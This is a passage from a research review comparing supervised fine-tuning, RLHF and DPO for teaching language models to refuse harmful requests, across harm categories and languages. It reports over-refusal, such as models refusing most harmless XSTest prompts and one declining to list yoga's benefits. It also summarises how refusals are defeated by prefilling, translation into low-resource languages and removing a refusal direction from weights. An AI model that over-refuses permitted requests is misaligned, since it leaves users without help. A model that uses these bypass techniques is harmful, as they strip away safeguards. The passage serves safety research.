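| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 2.2 / 2.0 | 38.2 / 41.6 | 37.0 / 15.1 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 1.0 / 0.2 | 15.0 / 4.1 | 58.5 / 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.5 / 1.5 | 37.0 / 27.0 | 42.2 / 16.3 |
| LRC-4B, 4 billion | 0.5 / 0.5 | 50.7 / 45.3 | 18.8 / 8.9 |

Ordinary SFT did surprisingly well on plain questions about new kinds of harm. The Llama model, for instance, gave harmful replies to 10 of 405 questions. Even if all 10 were among the 270 questions in unseen categories, the rate there would be only 3.7%, whereas the untrained model failed on 59% of the whole set. On every model, jailbreaks from the same collection succeeded at least ten times as often as plain questions. Mismatched generalization seems to be more a problem with disguised requests than with new kinds of harm.

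This result is less impressive than it looks, partly because a category missing from the Chinese training data may have had a close equivalent in the English data. The models had also become very cautious. After ordinary SFT, the Llama model fully answered only 30% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and the Gemma model only 24.4%. A model this quick to refuse would refuse many new kinds of harmful prompts without distinguishing them from harmless ones. Safe-role SFT raised these shares to 54% and 42%, so indiscriminate refusal explains less of its low attack success rates.

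### What the ratio between categories measures

Because both recipes did so well on plain questions, Pang and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar categories under prefilling. Their measure is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{ASR on categories absent from training}}{\text{ASR on categories used in training}}$$

A lower ratio is meant to show better generalization. On the Chinese collection, the Qwen model's ratio was 0.86 after ordinary SFT and 0.55 after safe-role SFT. On the English collection, the two methods had similar ratios. Safe-role SFT had a lower ratio in most of the other comparisons.

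A ratio below 1 means the attack worked less often on the unfamiliar categories than on the familiar ones. Generalization from the training data can't explain that, so the unfamiliar categories must have been easier to refuse for some other reason. The ratio is therefore useful for comparing training recipes on the same categories, but one recipe's ratio alone is little evidence of how well its refusals generalize.

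The ratios also don't show the actual rates. Together with the overall results, they imply that after ordinary SFT, prefilling worked on the Qwen model about 41% of the time in familiar categories and 35% in unfamiliar ones. After safe-role SFT, it worked about 21% and 12% of the time. Changing the training recipe made a much bigger difference than moving from familiar to unfamiliar categories.

This strongly supports the view that the data matter, since both models learned through the same loss from the same harmful questions. It doesn't show which part of the data helped, because the safe-role refusals gave different reasons and the rest of the training data was a character's opinions instead of ordinary conversations.

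The advantage also depended on the starting model. On a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions, prefilling worked 28.6% of the time after safe-role SFT and 17.2% after ordinary SFT, averaged over three sets of requests. Pang and colleagues suggest that the new role conflicted with behavior the model had already learned.

### Whether RL would cover more kinds of harm

RL has no obvious way to make up for a kind of harm missing from the training prompts, because it generates new replies but no new requests. If no training prompt concerns blackmail, even a reward model that detects blackmail perfectly makes no direct difference. Any advantage over supervised fine-tuning would have to be indirect, for example if RL gave the language model a broader representation of harm or did less damage to the one it had from pretraining.

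In a small RL experiment, Pang and colleagues applied Safe RLHF, the method behind Beaver, to LRC-4B. The average attack success rate across five tests barely changed, from 37.2% to 37.4%, while ordinary SFT cut it to 22.2%. Under prefilling, RL raised the rate from 24.7% to 52.4%. But the experiment used only 1% of the method's usual dataset and ran for less than four minutes on four processors, so it is better evidence about RL with too little training than about RL as developers use it. The paper also gives no separate RL results for familiar and unfamiliar categories.

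Released models can differ widely on a particular kind of harm, such as harmful persuasion. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for extreme positions without disguising the requests. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Such a gap could come from a category missing from the safety data or from a company's decision about what its model should refuse. An experiment on generalization therefore has to fix the refusal policy first, then train SFT and RL copies on the same harm categories and test both on categories left out of training.

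## Transfer of refusal to other languages

Refusal training often fails when a harmful request is translated, even though the harm is the same. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the same harmful requests in 18 languages. In the nine high-resource languages, which included French, Chinese and Turkish, 0 to 2% of the relevant replies were harmful, compared with 25 to 38% in the nine low-resource languages, which included Hausa, Igbo and Urdu.

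OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF, and the model still had a gap in refusal between English and other languages, so reward training doesn't close that gap by itself. SFT alone might leave a wider gap if it ties refusal to English words such as "hack".

### SFT and RLHF on the same translated data

Shen and colleagues tested both methods on the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training. They used a translation model to translate safety examples from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between replies, into nine more languages. Five of the ten languages were high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five were low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). For SFT, they trained the model on the harmless replies. They then trained the SFT model further with RL, using a reward model they had trained on preference pairs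 in all ten languages.

GPT-4 sorted the replies, translated back into English, into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. The harmful rate leaves out the irrelevant ones.

| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource (%) | Harmful rate, low-resource (%) | Relevant replies, high-resource (%) | Relevant replies, low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
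| SFT, then RLHF | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's Llama 2 Chat | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

SFT cut the harmful rate by 20 points in high-resource languages and by 10 in low-resource ones. RLHF then raised it by about 9 and 7 points respectively, the opposite of what we would expect if RL taught refusal better than SFT. (Some of the reductions the paper reports don't match its harmful rates. For SFT in high-resource languages, it reports 23.0 points instead of 20.0.) Meta's chat model, which had far more safety training, did much better, but it too improved less in low-resource languages.

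### What the harmful rate leaves out

Most replies from the base, SFT and RLHF models were irrelevant, which makes the rates misleading. Multiplying the harmful rate by the share of relevant replies gives the share of all requests that got a harmful reply. In low-resource languages, this was about 20% for the base model, 20% after SFT, 18% after RLHF and 21% for Llama 2 Chat, so none of the training noticeably reduced harmful help. The share of requests refused did change. It rose from 5% to 8% after SFT, fell back to 5% after RLHF and was 16% for Llama 2 Chat.

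In high-resource languages, the SFT and RLHF models also look much more alike on this measure, as each gave harmful replies to about 22% of all requests. The SFT model refused 16% of requests and the RLHF model 11%. SFT still does better, but by less than the table suggests.

The absolute rates are also doubtful. Shen and colleagues report a harmful rate of 30% for Llama 2 Chat in English, while Mazeika and colleagues found that the same model complied with only 0.8% of plain harmful requests. The two studies used different requests, but the strict judge used by Shen and colleagues may also explain part of the gap. Under its instructions, a reply was harmful if the model engaged with the request and stayed on topic, so a warning or a vague answer could count. The same judge scored all four models, so their order is more trustworthy than the rates.

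### A reward model that could only guess

RLHF did badly here largely because its reward model was inaccurate. Given one harmless and one harmful reply, the reward model scored the harmless one higher 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages such as Spanish and French, and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones such as Hausa and Igbo. Choosing at random would give 50%, so in low-resource languages the reward would push the language model toward harmful replies about as often as toward harmless ones.

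The reward model's training data included translated pairs in all of these languages, so the cause wasn't a lack of examples in low-resource languages. An extra training technique meant to make reward models more consistent raised accuracy to only 65.9% and 49.9%.

This confirms that RL can transfer refusal to a language only if the reward works in that language. It provides little evidence about RL with a better reward. Shen and colleagues' GPT-4 judge, which read English translations of the replies, was one candidate for such a reward, but they didn't try using a judge like it for training.

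Other evidence is mixed. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) cites a study of summarization in which RLHF with English reward models improved summaries in other languages. Judging a summary may depend on skills that the model has in many languages, such as matching a summary to its source. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which English preference training and reward models improved refusals in other languages, but describes transfer to low-resource languages as heavily disputed.

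### Whether pretraining sets the limit

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to pretraining. The base model was almost equally harmful in both groups of languages, and the gap appeared only after safety training, even though the training data were balanced across languages. When they trained models in one language at a time, SFT in English cut the harmful rate in English from 86% to 43%. SFT in Kamba, a language spoken in Kenya, barely changed the rate in Kamba, from 74% to 75%, and RLHF raised it to 78%. They argue that pretraining included too little Kamba for the model to learn from safety examples in that language.

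To test this, they ran the same SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than for ordinary Llama 2 in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between the groups stayed at 13.2 points. The drop in low-resource languages fits their explanation, but the extra pretraining helped those languages no more than the others.

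Poor translation could also explain why the Kamba training failed. A model with 1.3 billion parameters translated the training examples, and languages with little text are hard for translation models too. If the Kamba refusals were garbled, more pretraining would not have made them useful. The same model translated the test prompts and turned the replies back into English. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this translation added noise to their evaluation.

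### Safety training in English alone

Refusal learned in English hardly left English in these experiments, whichever method taught it.

| Training | English (%) | Four other high-resource languages (%) | Five low-resource languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86 | 75 | 80 |
| SFT in English | 43 | 71 | 82 |
| RLHF in English | 60 | 70 | 79 |

RLHF again did worse than SFT in English itself. In the other languages, the differences between the methods are too small to mean much.

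In newer models, training on English refusals affects safety in other languages less predictably. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on the same safe refusals of 802 English jailbreak prompts, using the SFT loss but updating only a small set of weights. On MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages, the average attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 11.0% for Llama 3.1, but rose from 19.9% to 21.7% for Qwen3 and from 10.9% to 23.5% for Gemma 2.

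Adding translations of the same examples lowered the rate to 2.2% for Llama, 8.8% for Qwen and 1.6% for Gemma. The translated set was also several times larger, so some of the improvement may come from the number of examples. When the team trained Llama 3.1 on all the languages except Bengali, attack success in Bengali still fell from 65.7% to 12.8% on one test and from 72.9% to 15.2% on another. Training in several languages seems to make refusal depend less on the language of the request, much as training on varied commands made the Sokoban model use its instructions.

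### Why training against toxic text crosses languages

Li and colleagues found strong transfer from English alone, but they trained language models to avoid toxic text, such as insults and obscenities, rather than to refuse requests. They used DPO with 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then gave the models the beginnings of offensive texts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

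Larger models improved less. The chance fell from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 and from 56.8% to 23.2% for Aya 23, both with 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues think this is because they updated less than 2% of the larger models' parameters. After training, the text was also somewhat less fluent, and the larger models' text was less varied.

They explain the transfer by neurons that several languages share. In each layer of the network, one component adds up contributions from thousands of neurons:

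$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $a_j$ is how strongly neuron $j$ responds to the current text, and $v_j$ is a fixed vector that makes certain tokens more likely. To find neurons that contribute to toxic text, the team trained a classifier on toxic English comments and picked the 100 neurons whose $v_j$ best matched what the classifier had learned. Thirty-six of these were active when mGPT continued offensive English prompts.

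Both parts of these neurons were multilingual. A single $v_j$ could promote sexual words in English, Spanish, Russian and German, and the neurons responded to offensive prompts in many languages. When the researchers turned down these 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in the model, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO training in English had a similar effect, making the neurons respond less in every language.

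Toxicity fell more in languages that the model represented more similarly to English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by how often the model's internal representation of a sentence could be used to pick out its English translation. The measure had a correlation of 0.73 with the drop in toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation in that drop between languages. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four of the 17 languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data.

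Avoiding toxic text is probably easier to transfer than refusal because the model only has to stop promoting certain words. Useful instructions for getting into a neighbor's email account may contain no offensive words, so turning down the toxic neurons wouldn't stop the model from writing them. To refuse, the model has to recognize from a politely worded request that the answer would be harmful, then write something quite different from the help requested. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found little transfer for refusing harmful instructions, even from English to Chinese.

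The experiment didn't test SFT, so it can't show that DPO transfers better. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which supervised training to remove toxicity transferred poorly, but that study trained other kinds of models to rewrite toxic sentences. The 17 languages also had to be ones that the toxicity scorer supports, so none was truly low-resource.

### SFT against DPO in six languages

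Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, compared SFT with DPO on refusal. They started from an early version of Aya 23 with 8 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. The training data covered English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic, and about 15% of the examples concerned safety. Two other models each wrote a reply to every harmful prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better one. SFT used only the chosen reply, while DPO used both.

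Native speakers of each language wrote the harmful test prompts. GPT-4 and human raters judged the replies to random samples of them.

| Training | Harmful replies according to GPT-4 (%) | Harmful replies according to people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 30.8 | 56.7 |
| SFT | 11.2 | 25.6 |
| DPO | 22.3 | 38.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.4 | 30.5 |

DPO alone was far less effective than SFT, and adding DPO after SFT made the model more useful but no safer. Its replies to ordinary prompts beat the original model's 71% of the time, up from 67.4% after SFT alone. Human raters judged about twice as many replies harmful as GPT-4 did, but they ranked the four models in the same order.

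But the ranking depended on the training data. The team labeled each harmful prompt "global" if people anywhere would recognize the harm, or "local" if it depended on a particular culture or history. With both kinds in the training data, SFT and SFT followed by DPO performed almost equally on the full set of test prompts. With only local examples, SFT followed by DPO produced harmful replies to 7.6% of local prompts and 8.0% of global ones, compared with 10.9% and 11.0% for SFT alone.

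All six languages were in the training data, so this experiment tests how well each method works in several languages at once, not whether refusal transfers to new ones. None of them was as scarce in training text as Kamba or Igbo.

### SFT against DPO in unfamiliar languages

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested them in ten languages. GPT-4o wrote a safe and an unsafe reply to each training prompt, in the language of the prompt. SFT used the safe reply and DPO used both.

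On MultiJail, SFT and DPO had similar average attack success rates on three of the four models: 15.6% and 14.1% on Qwen2.5, 17.1% and 19.5% on Qwen3, and 8.5% and 8.4% on Llama 3. On Llama 2 Chat, the rates were 26.0% for SFT and 18.7% for DPO. The pattern is clearer when the four training languages are separated from the six others (Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese). Each cell gives the average for the training languages, then for the others.

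| Model | Before (%) | After SFT (%) | After DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 14.0 / 24.4 | 5.8 / 22.1 | 6.2 / 19.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.7 / 27.0 | 4.9 / 25.2 | 9.8 / 26.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 23.3 / 21.2 | 12.2 / 35.2 | 18.7 / 18.7 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 9.7 / 28.9 | 4.0 / 11.5 | 3.3 / 11.9 |

SFT did better in the training languages on three of the models. In the other languages it lost most or all of that lead, and it made Llama 2 Chat much worse. This is some evidence that SFT fits the training examples more closely and generalizes less.

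Most of the damage to Llama 2 Chat came from Thai and Swahili. After SFT, the attack success rate rose from 51.4% to 95.9% in Thai and from 32.1% to 94.9% in Swahili, whereas DPO lowered both slightly. But Qin and colleagues count a reply as a successful attack if it is either unsafe or invalid, meaning unnatural or irrelevant to the request, so SFT may have ruined the model's Thai and Swahili instead of making it more willing to help. SFT also lowered the model's average score on a multilingual knowledge test from 32.1% to 24.0%, whereas DPO barely changed it. Llama 3's score on the same test fell from 48.2% to 41.5% after DPO and to 17.7% after SFT, a drop so large that low attack success after SFT is not much of an achievement.

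The same scoring rule explains the worst result for both methods. On Qwen3, attack success in Swahili was 94.9% before training, 96.2% after SFT and 94.9% after DPO. Qin and colleagues break down the Swahili results only for their own method. One version of it had an attack success rate of 63.8%, with invalid replies making up 57.1 points and unsafe replies 6.7. Qwen3 apparently can't write usable Swahili, so no kind of refusal training could do well on this test. Without Swahili, Qwen3's average attack success fell from 13.5% before training to 8.3% after SFT and 11.1% after DPO.

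Neither this study nor the one on Aya reports over-refusal.

### Borrowing the refusal from English

Like Fu and colleagues, Qin and colleagues had models learn from frozen copies of themselves, without written refusals. The frozen copy, or teacher, receives a request in a language such as Bengali, the English original, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The model being trained, or student, receives only the Bengali request. The teacher writes the training replies in the off-policy version, and the student writes them in the on-policy version.

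The two versions share the same prompts, teacher and loss, so they come close to isolating the effect of who writes the replies. These are the average attack success rates over the ten languages:

| Model | MultiJail, off-policy (%) | MultiJail, on-policy (%) | PKU-SafeRLHF requests, off-policy (%) | PKU-SafeRLHF requests, on-policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 10.4 | 5.9 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
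| Qwen3 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 8.9 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

On-policy training, in which a model practices on its own replies, was clearly better on two models and made little difference on the other two. This is decent evidence that it can help some models refuse in more languages.

The teacher made a larger difference. On Llama 3, attack success in Swahili was 69.5% before training, 50.8% after SFT and 53.3% after DPO. It fell to 6.0% after off-policy training with the English-aided teacher and to 4.1% after the on-policy version. Swahili was not among the training languages, so Llama 3 must already have known enough of it to refuse in it. When the researchers gave the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English request and the reasoning instruction, average attack success over all ten languages was 11.6%, compared with 2.0%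 for the full on-policy method.

The method can only transfer refusals the model already gives in English, and it needs accurate translations of the requests. Within those limits, it shows that a weakness in a low-resource language can persist after both SFT and DPO and still be fixed without more pretraining.

### How much of the English refusal signal survives

Zhang and colleagues looked for neurons involved in refusal in more than one language. Unlike Li and colleagues, they studied the attention layers, which move information between tokens. They called a neuron a safety neuron if removing it strongly changed the model's response to jailbreak prompts but not to ordinary ones. Some of the safety neurons for Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali were also safety neurons for English. These shared neurons made up less than 0.3% of the total.

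Languages that shared more safety neurons with English tended to have lower attack success rates. Disabling the shared neurons made the models less safe in the other languages, while disabling the same number of random neurons had much less effect. This is evidence that the shared neurons help make the models safe in those languages. The number of shared neurons also rose after the multilingual training that made Llama 3.1 safer.

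In some African languages, the connection to English is very weak. Oppong and colleagues translated harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected them. In each language, the team subtracted a model's average internal state on safe prompts from its average on harmful ones. The result is a vector that represents how the model separates the two. They then calculated how much of the English vector $r_{\text{en}}$ appears in the vector $r_\ell$ for language $\ell$:

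$$\text{retained} = 100 \times \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

If harmful and safe prompts differ in Hausa exactly as they do in English, the result is 100%. If they differ just as much but in an unrelated way, it is 0%. A negative result means that harmful prompts in that language move the model slightly toward its state on safe English prompts. These are the results at a middle layer:

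| Language | Mistral (%) | Llama (%) | Qwen2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |

Swahili in Llama is the only case above 10%, and native speakers also found that Llama refused better in Swahili than in the other three languages. Cultural references don't explain the weak transfer, because when the team rewrote the prompts to fit local contexts, the models' vectors for the literal and rewritten versions were nearly identical (similarity 0.95 to 0.996).

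A model with a low figure may still understand the request. Mistral, for example, answered a harmful Swahili request in fluent, correct Swahili. But the models also often repeated the prompt, switched languages or produced broken Amharic script, which may mean that they didn't understand the request in those cases. The measurements are correlational and cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The results show how poorly the English signal carries over to other languages, but not whether it carries over better with SFT or RL, because Oppong and colleagues didn't compare the two.

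### Language against method

The language of the request affects attack success much more than the choice between SFT and a preference method. On Llama 3 after SFT, attack success on MultiJail was 3.5% in Italian and 50.8% in Swahili. Replacing SFT with DPO changed the Swahili rate by only 2.5 points. The contrast is smaller in Shen and colleagues' experiment, where the two groups of languages differed by 13 points after SFT, while SFT and RLHF differed by 7 to 9 points.

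A language's share of the pretraining data is probably an important reason why refusal holds up better in some languages than in others, but it is an imperfect predictor. Before any extra training, attacks on Llama 2 Chat succeeded 9.5% of the time in Javanese, which Qin and colleagues class as low-resource, and 51.4% of the time in Thai, which they class as medium-resource. Llama 3 was safer in Bengali than in Italian. Li and colleagues' measure of how closely a language aligns with English inside the model may predict transfer better than the amount of text does, but they tested it on toxicity, not refusal.

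The training data can also make up for much of a language's disadvantage. Llama 3's results in Swahili and Llama 3.1's in Bengali each improved by about 50 points or more without any training examples in those languages. Whether RL could do the same is unknown, because the only RL runs in these comparisons used a reward model that was no better than chance in the languages that mattered most.

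## What each method changes inside the model

Attack success rates measure how often refusal fails, but not how a model produces a refusal. SFT and RL might build different refusal mechanisms, or RL might only make the same mechanism trigger more reliably. To find out, researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt and generates a reply.

### Adding and removing a direction

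A model represents each token as a long list of numbers at each layer. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has 16 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per token. A direction is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across that list. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find a direction linked to refusal, with the same subtraction that Oppong and colleagues later applied to African languages.

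By itself, the resulting direction $r$ shows only that the model's state differs between the two kinds of prompt. To test whether refusal depends on that difference, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Adding $r$ on a harmless prompt should cause a refusal. Removing it on a harmful prompt should prevent one. With $\hat r$ for $r$ scaled to length 1, removal changes an activation $x$ to

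$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

Suppose, for example, that $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (2, 1)$. The part of $x$ along $\hat r$ has length 2. Removing it leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which preserves whatever $x$ encoded at right angles to $\hat r$.

Arditi and colleagues tried this on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In every one, removing a single direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Adding random directions doesn't cause these refusals, according to *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026).

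Six of the 13 models had learned to refuse through fine-tuning and seven through preference training, so preference training doesn't prevent this weakness. When the direction was edited out of the models' weights and no system prompt was used, attacks succeeded 75 to 79% of the time on three fine-tuned Qwen models and 61 to 80% of the time on three Llama 2 models trained with RLHF. With the default system prompts, the Qwen rates hardly changed, but the Llama rates fell to between 4 and 23%. RLHF may have taught Llama 2 to follow safety instructions more closely, but the two families differ in too many other ways to tell.

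### One model at several stages of training

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared released versions of OLMo 2 1B from before SFT, after SFT, after DPO and after RL. The base model refused few of the 60 harmful prompts, while every later version refused nearly all of them. The refusal direction was present after SFT and changed little afterwards, so DPO and RL seem to have kept the mechanism that SFT built.

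Removing the direction had a much smaller effect after SFT than after the later stages, so the SFT model's refusals were the hardest to break on this test. The training method may not be the cause, because the stages also differ in their data and in how long they ran. The comparison doesn't test RL for safety either, because the RL stages added no safety data (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*).

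Labunets traces the direction partly to how refusals begin. For a refusal whose first token is $k^*$, SFT pushes the last layer's activation along

$$w_{k^*} - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the vector that the model uses to score token $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability it currently gives that token. If every refusal begins with "I", every example pushes toward the same vector. Different first words push in different directions. Labunets measures the spread of these targets by 1 divided by the share of the most common first token. The measure is 1 if all refusals begin alike and 8 if eight openings are equally common, but only 2 if one opening accounts for half of the refusals.

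To test the idea, Labunets used SFT to train copies of OLMo to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts. The number of different first words in the refusals ranged from 1 to 16 across copies, and the copies were compared once each refused at least 60% of the time. Removing the refusal direction had less effect on copies trained with more varied first words. All the copies were trained with SFT, so the difference came from the wording of the refusals. The experiment was small, and an attacker who removed several directions at once might still succeed.

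### SFT, written reasoning and preference pairs

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared training methods on base versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each with SFT on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. For a second copy, they added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. They trained a third with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which combines the SFT loss on the better of two replies with a term that favors that reply over the worse one.

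ORPO uses fixed pairs, as DPO does, so it can't substitute for RL on the model's own replies. The team left out on-policy methods because generating new replies during training would have made the data harder to match. The data still didn't match exactly, since ORPO trained on 11,179 pairs from the safety dataset instead of the mixture of 20,000 prompts.

Each cell gives the attack success rate on 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, then the over-refusal rate on XSTest.

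| Training | Llama 3.1 (%) | Gemma 2 (%) | Qwen3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5 / 6.0 | 59.1 / 0.4 | 51.2 / 17.2 |
| SFT | 47.8 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 62.4 |
| SFT with written reasoning | 45.3 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 21.8 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

ORPO blocked far more jailbreaks than SFT and refused fewer harmless requests. But it used nearly three times as many safety examples, and it may have done more damage to general ability. On 200 multiple-choice questions, the Llama model scored 35.5% after SFT and 28.5% after ORPO, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

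In all three models, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. Adding reasoning to the replies therefore changed the direction more than switching from SFT to preference training with ORPO did. Some of this difference could be due to timing, because a model that reasons first can start writing before determining whether to refuse.

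To find which parts of each model cause refusal, the team used activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful prompt, replaced the activation at one place with the one from a harmless prompt, and measured

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

where $L$ is how strongly the model favors a refusing token over a complying one. If $L$ is 6 on the harmful prompt, −2 on the harmless one and 2 after the replacement, then $\Delta$ is 0.5, so that one place accounts for half of the difference. A negative value means that the part works against refusal.

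In Llama, the most influential part after SFT was a single attention head (one unit of an attention layer), which worked against refusal with an effect of −0.33. After SFT with reasoning, the most influential part was an MLP block, which processes each token separately, with an effect of 0.90. After ORPO, the influence was spread over several MLP blocks. But in Gemma, both SFT and ORPO spread refusal fairly evenly over many parts, and Qwen relied mainly on MLP blocks after all three kinds of training. So SFT doesn't always concentrate refusal in a few places. The rankings of Gemma's parts by influence were also unstable. When the team resampled the test prompts, the new rankings correlated with the original ones at only 0.45 for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO.

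### Pushing the models toward and away from refusal

Nguyen and colleagues also added the refusal direction to the models at different strengths. In Gemma, the highest strength lowered the attack success rate from 43.2% to 35.2% after SFT and from 36.0% to 17.2% after SFT with reasoning, with little effect on general knowledge. After ORPO, the rate was already 3.2% and fell only to 2.8%.

In Qwen, the strongest push cut the rate from 32.8% to 5.6% after SFT and from 16.4% to 7.6% after ORPO. But knowledge scores also fell, from 59.0% to 30.0% for the SFT model and from 49.5% to 34.0% for the ORPO model, so some of the added safety may come from damage to the model's general abilities. Llama was even more fragile, and its SFT and ORPO copies got every knowledge question wrong at half that strength.

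Pushing a model *away* from refusal is a more informative test of how easily its refusal breaks. This was done only for Gemma after ORPO and Qwen after SFT, to reduce over-refusal, and it raised attack success from 3.2% to 4.0% on Gemma and from 31.2% to 39.6% on Qwen. I wouldn't attribute this difference to ORPO, because the base models differ too.

### Why uniform refusals are easy to lose

Uniform wording may also explain why later training removes refusals so easily. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, by Binchi Zhang and colleagues, describes standard refusals as very different from anything else the model writes. Half of a Llama 3 chat model's replies to harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening in its replies to ordinary prompts appeared only about 1% of the time.

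The team trained Llama 3 to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a safe reply written for each prompt. The model learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence about equally fast, reproducing either one almost perfectly within roughly 100 steps, even on harmful prompts it hadn't seen. So it could tell which prompts called for the fixed reply, but the reply's meaning made little difference to how it learned.

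Fixed replies also produced much larger gradients than natural ones. On a batch of four prompts, the size of the output-layer gradient was 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary string and 7.3 for the natural replies. The team argues that a reply the model would hardly ever write is as easy to overwrite as it is to fit.

They therefore tried safe replies closer to the model's usual writing. The standard replies were fixed refusals for SFT and a public dataset's own pairs for DPO. The new SFT replies explained why each request was harmful. For DPO, the team sampled 50 replies per prompt from the model itself and chose pairs using separate scores for helpfulness and harm. After safety training, the team trained every model further on harmless instructions. Each table cell gives the share of harmful replies before and after that further training.

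| Method and model | Standard replies (%) | Natural replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen2.5 | 49.3 / 74.8 | 28.8 / 58.7 |
| SFT, Mistral | 23.9 / 86.5 | 10.5 / 70.1 |
| SFT, Llama 3 | 41.9 / 79.8 | 35.1 / 60.6 |
| DPO, Mistral Instruct | 0.1 / 75.4 | 0.2 / 71.3 |
| DPO, Alpaca | 66.3 / 86.8 | 58.1 / 84.4 |
| DPO, Vicuna | 7.6 / 48.5 | 3.5 / 45.8 |

After the further training, natural replies had an advantage of 16 to 19 points over fixed refusals under SFT, but only 2 to 4 under DPO. Much of the SFT advantage existed before that training. On Qwen, natural replies didn't hold up better, as harmful replies rose by 30 points with them and by 26 with fixed refusals. On Llama they clearly did, with a rise of 26 points compared with 38 for fixed refusals. They also held up better on Llama when the further training was on mathematics, where the refusal rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2% with natural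 replies and from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed ones. Over-refusal before the further training was nearly the same, at 9.6% and 9.2%.

Refusal also broke down in the Mistral model trained with DPO, whose harmful replies rose from almost none to more than 70%. The SFT and DPO rows start from different models, so they don't show which method's refusals last longer.

The choice of safe reply also mattered within DPO. In a separate comparison on Alpaca, the team chose either the safe replies most predictable to the original model or the least predictable ones. Training on the least predictable ones led to slightly fewer harmful replies right after safety training (12.9% against 14.8%), but more after further training (65.8% against 58.6%).

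### Whether internal differences predict attacks

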